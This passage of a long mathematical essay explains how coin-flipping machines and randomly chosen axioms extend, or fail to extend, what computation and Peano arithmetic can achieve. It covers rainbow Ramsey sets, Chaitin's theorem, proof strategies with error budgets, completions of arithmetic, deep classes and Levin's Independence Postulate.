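A variation on the majority vote shows why. Suppose that a machine produced such an f with positive probability. We can raise that probability to 0.99 by fixing a suitable initial sequence of coin flips. For each n, an ordinary program could simulate the machine until runs with a total probability of 0.9 had given a value for f(n), and then let g(n) be one more than the largest of those values. For each n, f(n) is then below g(n) with probability at least 0.9, so with probability at least 0.9, f(n) is below g(n) for infinitely many n. In those runs f fails to dominate the computable function g, so the machine cannot succeed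 with probability 0.99.

### Rainbows

Many theorems state that for every object of one kind there is an object of another kind. Each such theorem gives a task, which is to find the second object given a program that computes the first. For the rainbow Ramsey theorem, an algorithm can do this task if it has access to coin flips, but not without them.

If every pair of natural numbers is given one of finitely many colours, Frank Ramsey's original theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The rainbow version allows infinitely many colours but limits how often each may appear, for example to two pairs. It guarantees an infinite set, called a rainbow, in which no two pairs have the same colour. If {1, 5} and {2, 5} are both red, a rainbow cannot contain 1, 2 and 5 together.

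A program can colour the pairs so that no program can print an infinite rainbow on its own. But in *The Strength of the Rainbow Ramsey Theorem*, Csima and Mileti (2008) showed that a program with access to coin flips can print one. Their result holds for every 2-random sequence, meaning one that passes all the statistical tests a program with the halting oracle could carry out. A sequence of fair coin flips is 2-random with probability 1.

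The simplest trap in building a rainbow shows why random choices help. Suppose that 1 is already in the set and that, for some y, the pairs {1, z} and {y, z} have the same colour for every large z. Adding y would then rule out every large number, so the set could never become infinite. There can be at most one such y, because a second would make three pairs share a colour, which isn't allowed. Each number in the set therefore creates at most one trap of this kind, and a random choice from a large enough range will probably avoid them all.

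A full proof also has to handle other cases, such as pairs that match for infinitely many z but not for all large z. According to *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016), Miller proved that finding rainbows is equivalent to the earlier task of avoiding one value at a time, where the programs can now use the halting oracle. Picking from m² numbers works for that task too. In *Somewhere over the rainbow Ramsey theorem for pairs*, Patey (2015) gives finding an infinite subset of a 2-random set as another equivalent task.

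### Tilings

Some tasks that look geometrical behave in the same way. One is to cover the infinite plane with square tiles so that the colours of touching edges always match, using a finite set of tile types and an unlimited supply of each. Levin describes classical constructions of sets that can tile the plane, but only in patterns that no program can produce. Any program that assigns a tile to each position leaves mismatched edges outside some finite region.

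People usually take this to mean that tiling with such a palette is impossible in practice. Levin questions that conclusion because of a later palette by Durand and colleagues. In every tiling with that palette, the border of a large square has complexity proportional to its length. Coin flips easily produce complex strings, so they might produce tilings as well.

Levin shows that coin flips help with some palettes. The construction encodes one infinite sequence s in the tiling and repeats its digits along the rows, so that any stretch of n tiles that avoids one special column carries roughly the first n/(log n)² digits of s. The edge colours can then exclude every s whose complexity is too low. No program can produce a sequence that passes, but a sequence of coin flips usually does, and the machine can fill in the tiles from it. With other palettes coin flips fail, as they do for completions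 of PA.

### Whether this counts as added computability

A sceptic can answer that it does not, because the Church-Turing thesis is about functions and these machines compute no new ones. The results of different runs also have nothing uncomputable in common. If every solution to a task let us compute the same function g, a machine that solved the task with positive probability would also give us g with positive probability, and g would be computable. So coins never help us answer an infinite family of yes-or-no questions through such a task.

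When a task asks for a finite answer to each input, coins can extend what machines can do only if no program can confirm every correct answer. If a program could, an ordinary program could solve the task without coins by trying all possible answers until it confirmed one.

The opposite answer is that these are well-defined tasks that no ordinary program can do, and that a machine with coins can do many of them with probability 99% or more. Someone who needs an infinite rainbow has no reason to care that another run would have found a different one. The machine can also do more than hand back its coin flips. Hölzl and Porter discuss a theorem of V'yugin's that a machine can, with probability as close to 1 as we like, print an uncomputable sequence from which no program can compute any algorithmically random sequence, including the original flips.

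The second answer seems right about tasks and is compatible with the first, which is about functions. Random sequences can also help to prove things about ordinary numbers. Conidis and Slaman (2013), in *Random reals, the rainbow Ramsey theorem, and arithmetic conservation*, start from a standard weak theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, and add an axiom that 2-random sequences exist. The resulting theory proves the rainbow Ramsey theorem, and from it some statements about natural numbers alone that the weak theory cannot prove. Peano arithmetic already proves all of those statements without an axiom about randomness.

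## Adding randomly chosen axioms to arithmetic

Randomness could still strengthen Peano arithmetic (PA) if each run of coin flips supplied a new axiom. Most long strings of coin flips have high complexity, but PA cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit, a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1971. So anyone with a coin can produce statements that are almost certainly true but that PA cannot prove.

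### Chaitin's theorem

A program can check every possible proof in PA, one after another, until it finds a proof of "x has complexity at least 1,000,000" for some string x, then print x and halt. The program has to contain the axioms of PA, a proof checker and the number 1,000,000, so suppose it is 10,000 bits long.

If the program found such a proof, it would print x, so the complexity of x would be at most 10,000. PA could prove this too, by following the program's run step by step, and would then prove contradictory statements about x. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the search never ends.

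A search for a different number m needs a program of nearly the same length, because m takes few bits to write down. The argument therefore works for every m above a limit slightly greater than 10,000. Stronger theories have limits too, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the shortest program that lists the theorems of ZFC had 5,000 bits, then ZFC could not prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has complexity above roughly 5,000, although almost all of these strings do.

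Counting programs takes only elementary arithmetic, so PA can prove that more than 99.9% of million-bit strings have complexity at least 999,990, but it cannot prove this about any particular string.

Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, mentions another proof that barely uses Kolmogorov complexity. One can write a program p that searches for a proof in PA that p behaves differently from some program q, then runs the first such q it finds. If the search succeeded, PA could also prove, by tracing p's steps, that p behaves exactly like q, which would make PA inconsistent. So the search never ends, and PA cannot prove that p behaves differently from any program. In particular, for any string x, PA cannot prove that p does not print x. If p is k bits long, PA therefore cannot prove that any string has complexity above k.

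### Lipton's proposal

In *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*, a blog post written with Kenneth Regan, Lipton (2011) suggested using coin flips to extend PA. One tosses a coin n times and adds the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least n − k, for some suitable k. In Shen's version k is 1,000, so the axiom is false with probability below 2^(−1000). If n is large enough, Chaitin's theorem implies that PA cannot prove the axiom.

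A false axiom of this kind would make the theory inconsistent, because PA could refute the axiom by proving that a short program prints the string. The theory would then prove every statement. The coin flips therefore have to be really random, as Lipton stressed. A pseudorandom generator could expand a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits that might look patternless, but the complexity of the result would be little more than 1,000 plus the length of the generator.

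Lipton also considered adding one axiom for every length n. With the same k each time, the error probabilities would add up without limit, so Lipton let k grow as 2 log n + C, with logarithms to base 2. The axiom for length n is then false with probability at most 2^(−C)/n², and the total risk is at most

2^(−C) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 2^(−C) × π²/6.

For C = 10 this is about 0.0016.

The mathematician Cristian Calude expected such a theory to prove nothing beyond what PA proves except facts about the complexity of strings. Lipton left open whether it might also prove something more interesting, such as the consistency of PA. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the larger theory leaves some sentence undecided. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Attempts to work around Goedel’s theorem by using randomness* pointed out that a random method could in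 principle be likely to give true axioms and also likely to settle some concrete question.

Shen replied to Lipton in the comments the next day, saying that any particular sentence that PA does not prove will almost certainly stay unprovable. Shen had raised the subject of random axioms at a conference in St Petersburg in 2006.

### A budget for error

In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) proved this for a much broader class of methods, which they call proof strategies. A reasoner starts with the axioms of PA and a capital ε, the highest probability of error they will accept. Ordinary logical steps leave the capital unchanged. To take a random step, the reasoner must already have proved that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a certain property. They then pick a member at random, add the axiom that it has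 the property, and subtract δ from their capital. The capital may never fall below zero, but the reasoner may choose each step based on earlier results.

For example, the set could be all 100-bit strings and the property could be having complexity at least 90. Each such axiom reduces the capital by 1/1,024, so a starting capital of 0.01 allows ten of them. Any other property also works if the reasoner can prove that enough members of the set have it.

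The method is safe, because the probability that the reasoner ends up with a false statement is at most ε. If they planned all the random steps in advance, this would follow from adding up the costs. When later steps depend on earlier results, different runs carry different risks, so Bienvenu and colleagues work backwards from the end. Suppose that the reasoner has capital γ left, has not yet accepted anything false, and takes a random step that costs τ. At most a fraction τ of the possible picks give a false axiom. After any other pick the reasoner has γ − τ left, and the part of the argument already completed shows that the probability of a later error is at most γ − τ. The total probability of error is therefore at most

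τ + (1 − τ)(γ − τ) = γ − τ(γ − τ) ≤ γ.

So if a strategy proves a particular sentence with probability greater than its starting capital, that sentence is true.

### Why fixed sentences stay out of reach

Under the same condition, PA already proves the sentence without any random axioms. A small case shows why.

There are at most 127 programs shorter than 7 bits, so PA can prove that at most 127 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings have complexity below 7. The reasoner picks one of the 1,024 strings at random and adds the axiom that its complexity is at least 7. The probability that this axiom is false is at most 127/1,024. Suppose a sentence F would follow from the axiom for 128 of the strings. The reasoner then proves F with probability 128/1,024, just above that bound.

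But at most 127 strings have complexity below 7, so at least one of those 128 has complexity 7 or more. PA can prove this without identifying the string. F follows whichever string it is, so PA proves F.

If F followed from the axioms for only 127 strings, the argument would fail, because all 127 might have complexity below 7. Their axioms would then be false, and a false axiom of this kind implies everything, including F.

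With several random steps, we again work backwards from the last one. If F is provable after more than a fraction τ of the possible picks at a step that uses τ of the allowed error ε, then F was already provable before that pick. The same calculation as for errors then shows that a sentence PA does not prove becomes provable with probability at most ε.

This settles Lipton's question. PA does not prove its own consistency, so Lipton's theory with C = 10 proves PA's consistency with probability below 0.2%. Having infinitely many axioms makes no difference, because each proof uses only finitely many of them.

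The new theory almost certainly proves something new, namely the random axiom itself, but that axiom is different every time. The theorem about fixed sentences resembles the one about computing fixed sequences, except that any positive probability of success was enough for sequences. A small probability of proving F shows nothing, because it could come entirely from false axioms.

Random axioms are unlikely to help prove each other. Suppose two strings x and y of the same large length n are chosen by coin tosses, and the axioms are that each has complexity at least n − 10. Once y is chosen, the axiom about y is a fixed sentence that PA does not prove, by Chaitin's theorem, so the axiom about x implies it with probability at most 1/1,024. Bienvenu and colleagues extend this to any fixed number of strings. If the strings are long enough, it is very likely that every combination of the axioms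 and their negations is consistent with PA.

### Shorter proofs

Shen raised the possibility in the abstract of the 2006 talk that random axioms may still make proofs much shorter. The argument about F turns a random proof into an ordinary one by treating many cases separately. For 100-bit strings and the property of having complexity at least 90, it combines 2^90 cases, which is more than 10^27, while the reasoner with a coin deals with only one. Bienvenu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that another conversion could produce much shorter proofs. If every random proof could be converted into an ordinary proof of polynomial length (bounded by a fixed power of the original length), then the problem classes NP and PSPACE would be the same.

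NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every NP question is also in PSPACE, because a program can try all possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

A typical PSPACE question is whether a formula such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z…" is true, where each variable can be true or false. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations of values. A program can work through them using little memory, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate in every case.

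An interactive proof replaces the certificate with an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier. The prover, traditionally called Merlin, has unlimited computing power. The verifier, Arthur, can do only polynomial-time calculations, but can toss coins whose results Merlin cannot influence. They translate the formula into arithmetic, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. If the formula begins with "for every x", Merlin must show that a certain polynomial P satisfies P(0) = P(1) = 1.

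The definition of P has too many steps for Arthur to carry out, so Merlin gives him a short list of coefficients, which define a polynomial Q. Arthur checks that Q(0) = Q(1) = 1, but Merlin might have lied about the coefficients, so Arthur picks a random number r and asks Merlin to show that P(r) = Q(r). The numbers come from a finite system in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 numbers, so if there are a million numbers to choose from, a false Q passes this test with probability at most 1 in 100,000. The claim that P(r) = Q(r) is simpler than the original one, and after a polynomial number of rounds Arthur can check the remaining claim directly.

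A reasoner can turn the conversation into a proof strategy by replacing each of Arthur's tests with a random axiom of the form "if P(r) = Q(r), then P and Q are the same polynomial". PA proves that this holds for all but a few values of r, so the axiom has only a small probability of being false. Every true formula of this type therefore has a random proof of polynomial length. If each also had an ordinary proof of polynomial length, that proof would be a certificate, and every question in PSPACE would be in NP.

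Most complexity theorists expect that NP and PSPACE are different, but as of early December 2026 no one has proved it. In November, the AI company Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. If NP and PSPACE were equal, random axioms might still shorten some proofs, but this argument would no longer show that they do.

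Some statements about random axioms may need very long proofs. Suppose we add to a theory the true axiom that a long string x is random. The original theory can prove that no proof of n bits or less in the enlarged theory leads to a contradiction, by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the number of proofs to check grows exponentially with n. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, conjectures that for a class of theories with finitely many axioms (which excludes PA), all of the original theory's proofs of this fact must be exponentially long. According to the conjecture, adding a true randomness axiom about another string of the same length would not help either if x is still random to someone who knows the other string.

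### Axioms about chosen strings

An axiom about a carefully chosen string can be far more powerful. For each length n, list the strings in order from 000… to 111…, and let r_n be the first with complexity at least n. There is always one, by the counting argument. Bienvenu and colleagues show that adding the axiom "r_n has complexity at least n" for infinitely many n gives a theory that proves every true Π1 statement.

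The proof turns each axiom into a time limit for halting programs. Every string of length n that comes before r_n has complexity below n, so some program shorter than n bits prints it. PA can confirm this by running all the shorter programs until the last of these strings has appeared. Let t be the number of steps this takes. As a toy example with n = 3, suppose that 000 appears after 5 steps, 001 appears after 900 steps and 010 never appears. Then r_3 is 010 and t is 900. (In reality, strings this short are useless because the argument ignores additive constants.)

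Now suppose that a program p, shorter than n by at least some fixed number of bits, halted after more than t steps. We could then find r_n by running p and counting its steps, running all programs shorter than n bits for the same number of steps, and taking the first string of length n that none of them had output. By then they would have output every string before r_n, and they never output r_n itself. This method takes only slightly more bits to describe than p, so r_n would have complexity below n, which contradicts the axiom. Therefore p either halts within t steps or never halts, and PA can determine which by simulating p for t steps.

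The axiom about r_n therefore settles every Π1 statement that amounts to a short enough program never halting. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a single axiom is enough to prove it, provided n is somewhat greater than the length of a program that looks for a counterexample. The axioms become stronger as n grows. By an extension of Chaitin's theorem, the axiom about r_n cannot prove that any string has complexity above n + c, where the constant c does not depend on n.

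No algorithm can find r_n for every n, and n coin flips produce it with probability only 2^(−n). Adding a huge number of axioms about other complex strings need not help. Let F be any sentence that PA does not prove. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, for every length n from 10 upwards, we can choose 1,023 out of every 1,024 strings of length n and add the true axiom that each has complexity at least n − 10, without making F provable. If no such choice existed at some length, F would follow from the axioms for every possible choice. But PA proves that at least one choice consists entirely of strings with the required complexity, so PA would already prove F.

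A typical string of coin flips is about as complex as r_n, but it contains almost no information about which programs halt. The complexity of r_n comes entirely from such information, because a program with the halting oracle could calculate the complexity of every string and so find r_n from n alone. It could not find a typical string of coin flips this way, because the counting argument also applies to programs with an oracle. The axiom for r_n therefore lets PA recover many facts about halting.

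### Precision and coverage

Even an axiom about r_n loses much of its power if it slightly understates the string's complexity. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if the axioms give a lower bound of n − c log n instead of n, then for some constant c they do not prove every true Π1 statement, even if we add one for every n. For a million-bit string, log n is only about 20. The earlier proof fails because PA can no longer rule out that a program slightly shorter than n bits will eventually print r_n. The method that starts from p might then find a different string without producing a contradiction.

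Much rougher information is enough if it covers every string. A theory that gives each string a lower bound of at least half its true complexity proves all true Π1 statements. Within PA, one can run programs until each string up to a given length has been printed from a description at most twice as long as its lower bound. The string whose shortest description found so far is longest must then have high complexity, and this again gives a time limit for shorter programs.

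Some information is enough to compute the answers to certain questions but not to prove them all. Certain algorithmically random sequences, used as oracles, let a program solve the halting problem. For any such sequence, we could add axioms to arithmetic saying that, for some fixed c, the first n digits have complexity at least n − c for every n. Complexity here must mean the version in which no valid program is the beginning of another. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if the resulting theory is consistent, it does not prove every true Π1 statement.

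They give a more surprising example in which each string has an axiom that lists two numbers, one of which is its complexity. Beigel and colleagues had shown that a program with any such correct list as an oracle can compute the exact complexity of every string. But for every sentence F that PA does not prove, there is a correct list whose axioms still do not prove F when added to PA. Since PA does not prove F, some structure satisfies the axioms of PA but makes F false. This structure may contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, so a program that really runs forever can count as halting there, and a string can have a lower complexity than it really has. For each string, the list contains its true complexity and its complexity in this structure. The axioms are then true of the ordinary numbers and also of this structure, where F is false, so they cannot prove F.

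## Completing arithmetic by chance or by any other means

Random axioms about complexity are very unlikely to settle any fixed sentence that PA leaves open. Completing PA is a different task, because many completions exist and any of them will do. Gödel's theorem shows only that no program can list the axioms of a completion. Levin points out that this doesn't rule out other methods, since coin flips can do some tasks with many right answers that no program can do. Chance might therefore complete PA, or some process that is neither mechanical nor random might.

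Gödel had hopes for the second possibility. In a 1961 text that Levin quotes, he wrote that new axioms "again and again become evident" from the meaning of the basic concepts of mathematics, and that a machine cannot imitate this. On this view, the incompleteness theorem does not prevent mathematicians from eventually answering every clearly posed yes-or-no question.

A completion of PA can contain false sentences. PA does not prove its own consistency, so we can add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent without creating a contradiction, and then complete the resulting theory. Only one completion consists entirely of sentences that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. We could use it to answer every halting question, so by the 1956 theorem coin flips would produce it with probability zero.

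A machine with the halting oracle can build a completion by going through all sentences in order. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with PA and the sentences kept so far, and otherwise keeps the negation. To test consistency, it uses the oracle to check whether a search for a contradiction would ever halt. But some completions are too weak to solve the halting problem. Jockusch and Soare (1972) showed that a completion can be exactly as powerful as the halting oracle, but never exactly as powerful as a weaker oracle for a set whose members a program can list.

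The only sequences that programs can compute from every completion of PA are the computable ones. A proof that chance fails therefore cannot rely on an uncomputable sequence that is computable from every completion. It also has to use something specific to PA, because coin flips can complete some other theories.

### A theory that coin flips can complete

Levin mentions an artificial theory that random choices complete with probability 99%, although it has no computable completion. We can build such a theory from a fact about complexity that Bienvenu and Porter state.

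The theory has basic sentences A1, A2, A3 and so on, where An means that the nth digit of an unspecified sequence is 1. A program lists the axioms, and whenever it discovers that a string of n digits has complexity below n − 7, it adds an axiom that the sequence does not begin with that string. To complete the theory, we flip a coin for each n and add either An or its negation. This settles every sentence, because all the others are combinations of the basic ones.

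The completion is inconsistent only if the flips begin with an excluded string. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program in a language where no valid program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^(−length) for all programs therefore add up to at most 1. An excluded string of n digits has a shortest program of m bits, where m is less than n − 7. The probability that the flips begin with this string is 2^(−n), which is less than 2^(−m)/128. Over all excluded strings, these probabilities add up to less than 1/128, so the flips complete the theory consistently with probability above 99.2%.

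No program can do the same. If a program listed the axioms of a completion, another could compute the digits of the sequence. The first n digits would then have complexity not much greater than log n, but the axioms rule out strings of such low complexity once n is large.

### Why Peano arithmetic is different

Completing PA is equivalent to filling in a table with one entry for each program and input, where the programs can output only 0 or 1. If the program halts on that input, the entry must be its output. If it runs forever, the entry may be 0 or 1.

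A completion of PA lets us fill in this table. We write 1 if the completion contains the sentence "this program outputs 1 on this input", and 0 if it does not. PA can verify every computation that halts, so the entries for those computations are correct.

Conversely, we can build a completion from a correct table. For each sentence F in turn, we take a program that adds F, and separately its negation, to PA and the sentences already chosen, and searches both sets for a contradiction. The program outputs 0 if F leads to a contradiction and 1 if its negation does. We look up the program's entry in the table and choose F if it is 1 and the negation if it is 0. If neither F nor its negation leads to a contradiction, the program runs forever and either choice is consistent.

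A machine that flips coins has probability zero of filling in the whole table. Jockusch and Soare proved this in 1972, and Bienvenu and Porter give a short proof based on work by Levin and Frank Stephan. The proof uses a program, Q, whose outputs contradict whatever the machine is most likely to enter for them. A standard theorem lets a program use a copy of its own text, so Q can find its own entries in the table.

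Suppose we want to keep the machine's probability of success below 1/8. Q sets aside 16 inputs and leaves its outputs on them undecided. It simulates the machine on all possible coin flips and adds up the probability of the runs that have filled in all 16 entries and have not yet contradicted Q. Whenever the total reaches 1/8, Q chooses an unused input. Some of these runs, with a total probability of at least 1/16, agree on the entry for that input, so Q outputs the opposite and makes them wrong. The probabilities of all runs add up to at most 1, so this can happen at most 16 times and Q never runs out of inputs. In the end, the runs that are still right have a total probability below 1/8.

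If all the runs filled in their entries at once, three or four inputs would be enough, because each output eliminates at least half of the surviving runs. Q needs more inputs because slow runs can fill in their entries after Q has given some of its outputs, and those entries can depend on the outputs.

To keep the probability below 2^(−k), Q needs 2^(k+1) inputs. The machine has to fill in the entries for every k, so it gets the whole table right with probability zero. Levin's bound is in terms of input length. A machine with coins gets the entries for all 2^n inputs of n bits right with probability at most c·2^(−n), where the constant c depends on the machine. Jockusch and Soare had shown only that this probability tends to zero.

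Levin also describes a method that comes close to this limit. Suppose a table has 1,024 entries. The number of correct tables is between 1 and 2^1024, so its base-2 logarithm, rounded up, is one of the 1,025 whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. The machine guesses this number, j, at random. It then runs all the programs and crosses out every table that conflicts with an output, until at most 2^j tables remain. If the guess was right, more than half of the remaining tables are correct, and the machine picks one of them at random. It therefore succeeds with probability above 1/2,050. If half of the programs halt, guessing each entry separately succeeds with probability only 2^(−512).

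Some algorithmically random sequences compute completions of arithmetic. Péter Gács and Antonín Kučera showed that every sequence, including the halting oracle, is computable from some random sequence. In *Martin-Löf random and PA-complete sets* (2006), Stephan proved that any random sequence that computes a completion also solves the halting problem, even though some completions are too weak to solve it themselves. The converse holds because the halting oracle can compute a completion, so *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) states the theorem as an equivalence. Stephan's theorem gives another proof that coin flips compute a completion with probability zero, because they solve the halting problem with probability zero.

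Barmpalias, Lewis and Ng proved that for every completion there are two algorithmically random sequences that together are exactly as powerful as the completion. *Relativized depth* (2021) gives a simpler proof, which uses sequences of 0s and 1s whose mth digit always differs from the output of program m on input m. Any such sequence can compute a completion and can be obtained by comparing two random sequences and writing 1 wherever they differ. If the completion is too weak to solve the halting problem, by Stephan's theorem neither random sequence can compute a completion on its own. The two must be related in a way that independent coin flips have probability zero of producing.

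### Negligible and deep classes

Logicians call a set of sequences negligible if a machine that flips coins has probability zero of producing any member of it. The proof with Q shows that the set of completions of PA is negligible, and it also gives a limit on the probability of producing a finite part of a completion.

Bienvenu and Porter call a set with this stronger property deep. Their definition applies when every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that a program can eventually rule out. Such a set is deep if the probability of producing n digits that begin some member falls to zero at least as fast as some computable bound, even for machines that are given n in advance.

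A negligible set need not be deep. Suppose we relax the task of completing PA so that a solution may begin with one failed attempt, up to the point where a program detects the failure, but must then continue with a completion. The new task is still negligible, because removing the failed attempt leaves a completion. But it isn't deep, because an ordinary program can print an acceptable beginning of any length. It only has to find an attempt of that length in which it has not yet detected an error. That attempt is acceptable whether it turns out to be correct or fails later.

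The sequences with no simple blocks, which coin flips cannot produce, also form a deep set. Logicians call these sequences shift-complex, and we can again require every block of length m to have complexity at least 0.99m − c. The proof that the set is deep uses a lemma by Andrei Rumyantsev. Suppose some random process generates strings of N digits. If N is large enough, we can list strings of at least some chosen length, with at most 2^(j/2) strings of each length j, such that the generated string contains a listed string with probability at least 1/2.

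A program can calculate such a list from the behaviour of a machine with coins. A listed string of length j can then be described by its position in the list, which takes about j/2 bits. This is well below 0.99j, so at least half of the machine's outputs contain a block that is too simple. As with Q, the program may need to make further lists for slow runs. Specifying which list a string is on takes a few more bits, but these do not matter if all the listed strings are long enough.

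Bienvenu and Porter also show that tasks from earlier work are deep, such as printing many complex strings of the same length. *Dimensionality and randomness* (2024) notes another of their examples, the class of trees that consist of incompressible strings and widen at some computable rate.

The name "deep" comes from Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth, which concerns how long it takes to produce an object from its shortest description. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints its first n digits within the limit is longer than the shortest program with no limit, by an amount that grows without bound as n increases. Computable sequences are not strongly deep because a short program can print them reasonably fast. Random sequences are not strongly deep either, because a program that quotes the digits in full runs quickly and no program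 is much shorter.

In *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, Bienvenu and Porter (2024) proved that every member of a deep set is strongly deep, so every completion of PA is strongly deep. They also proved that machines with coins have probability zero of producing any strongly deep sequence. This second result covers more than the members of deep sets, since some strongly deep sequences belong to no deep set. It depends on considering every computable time limit, because for any single limit, a machine with coins has a positive probability of producing a sequence whose beginnings are harder to describe within that limit than without it.

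### Information about a fixed target

These results concern machines with coins, but Gödel was thinking of mathematicians. To cover other processes, Levin used a quantity that neither computation nor chance can be expected to increase. The mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Suppose x and y are strings of 1,000 coin flips each, and the last 300 flips of x are the first 300 of y. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but describing both takes only about 1,700 bits, so their mutual information is about 300 bits. If the two strings came from separate flips, their mutual information would almost certainly be close to zero.

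Levin proved in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) that running a program on x cannot increase the information x has about y by more than a constant that depends on the program. Adding random digits to x can increase that information, but the probability of gaining k bits or more is at most a constant times 2^(−k). For example, someone who guesses 20 binary digits of y by flipping coins is right about once in a million attempts.

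The law is not obvious, because Kolmogorov's original 1965 measure, the number of bits by which knowing y shortens the description of x, can increase when a program merely cuts off half of x. Mutual information as defined above equals, up to a constant, the number of bits by which knowing both y and the complexity of y shortens the description of x.

### What every completion contains

Levin next found a fixed target about which every completion contains a great deal of information. One such target is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts if it reads its program from coin flips. A program can approach Ω from below by running all programs and adding 2^(−length) for each one that halts. Once the sum agrees with the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω, no other program of 1,000 bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−1000) and change those digits. The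 first 1,000 digits therefore determine which programs up to that length halt, and they are also incompressible, up to a constant.

By Levin's theorem, any table that is correct for all n-bit inputs has nearly n bits of mutual information with roughly the first n digits of Ω. The shortfall is at most of order log log n. A full completion therefore has infinite mutual information with Ω. Bienvenu and Porter extended the bound to every member of every deep set, with a shortfall of order log n.

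This follows from how the program Q works. A universal machine that reads coin flips prints any given string x with probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so more probable strings have shorter descriptions. Q reduces the combined probability of all the correct tables to about 2^(−n). Someone who knows enough digits of Ω can tell when Q has produced its last output, and therefore which tables remain. They can then multiply the probabilities of these tables by 2^n and keep the total from going much above 1. This shortens the description of each table by about n bits, and that saving is by definition mutual information.

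It does not follow that a program could compute Ω from every completion. Andrei Muchnik pointed out to Levin that only computable sequences are computable from every completion. Laurent Bienvenu added that for some tables, the first n digits of Ω still take about n bits to describe even given the table.

The explanation is that mutual information is defined as if one knew the complexity of the table as well as the table itself. Given both, a short program can recover the digits of Ω. For n = 20, the table has about a million entries, so its complexity is a number up to about a million, which takes 20 bits to write down. For some tables, these 20 bits are as hard to work out from the table as the first 20 digits of Ω are. (This ignores constants, which would matter for such a small n.)

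### The Independence Postulate

Levin's Independence Postulate extends the conservation law from programs and chance to everything in the physical world. Suppose n bits are enough to define a sequence X mathematically, and k bits are enough to say where to find a sequence Y in the physical world, for instance with a bibliographical reference or an internet address. Then the mutual information of X and Y is less than k + n + c, for a small constant c. Both sequences may be far more complex than this bound.

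For example, X could be a list of all true arithmetical sentences of fewer than 10^10 symbols, and Y the library of all mathematical publications. Both are easy to specify, so the postulate implies that the library contains very little information about the list. If X and Y are both the first m digits of Ω, X has a short definition, so the address of Y must account for the rest of the information they share. Epstein (2023) works out in *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* that the address must be nearly m bits long, so specifying where the digits are takes about as many bits as writing them down.

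The argument against completing PA by any physical means then has three premises:

1. Ω has a short mathematical definition, as we have seen.
2. Every completion of PA has infinite mutual information with Ω. This is Levin's theorem.
3. No sequence with a finite address in the physical world has infinite mutual information with a sequence that has a finite mathematical definition. This is the Independence Postulate for infinite sequences.

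It follows that nobody can find a completion of PA anywhere in the physical world. The first two premises are proved, so anyone who thinks that mathematicians could complete PA has to reject the third.

Levin regards the postulate as a stronger form of the Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis doesn't restrict finite sequences, since all of them are computable, but the postulate applies to them too. The thesis also rules out only the target sequence itself. A completion of PA could contain much information about Ω without being enough to compute Ω, and the postulate rules out such a completion too.

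Levin's argument for the postulate starts from the premise that science explains complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones. The models it uses are deterministic or random, and neither kind can be expected to increase information about a fixed target. So if a complicated process, such as mathematicians thinking about axioms, produced unlimited information about Ω, some elementary process with no further explanation would have to produce it too. Quantum mechanics does not combine probabilities in the usual way, but Levin finds it hard to believe that any realistic new theory would allow a process to produce such information.

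Mathematicians do not start from nothing, so a theorem about machines that have only coins would leave open whether people could extract the information from their surroundings. By the conservation law, they could do this only if the information was already there.

The postulate still allows mathematicians to discover new axioms and to answer particular questions that PA leaves open. The answer to one yes-or-no question is a single bit. But the postulate rules out Gödel's larger hope that this process could in principle settle every question.

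### Objections to the postulate

One difficulty is that the theorem requires enormous tables. A table for all n-bit inputs has 2^n entries but need contain only about n bits of information about Ω. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266, so even a table with one entry per atom would cover only inputs of up to 266 bits. The postulate permits k + n + c bits of information, which might well allow the roughly 266 bits such a table needs, so the postulate gives little reason to think that any table small enough to write down is impossible.

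The postulate has more force against a method that could answer any question. If mathematicians could settle every question 10,000 bits long, or about half a page of text, the full table of answers would contain nearly 10,000 bits of information about Ω. But nobody could write out that table, so we would have to apply the postulate to answers the method would give rather than to a sequence that exists somewhere. Levin does not say in his statement of the postulate whether this is legitimate.

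Bienvenu and Porter note that Levin doesn't fully specify what it means to locate a sequence in the physical world, and leave the truth of the postulate open. This vagueness matters for an objection Epstein raises in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024). According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. If a physicist measures the spins of a million electrons, in one branch the results match the first million digits of Ω, and a short address such as "the physicist's notebook" seems enough to locate them.

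A defender of the postulate could reply that a full address must also specify the branch, which takes about a million bits. The postulate then holds, but an observer inside the branch would still have the digits at what looks like a short address. Even without many worlds, the digits could appear at a short address by luck, though only with probability 2^(−1,000,000). So the postulate needs either a definition of "address" that covers such cases or an exception for extremely improbable events.

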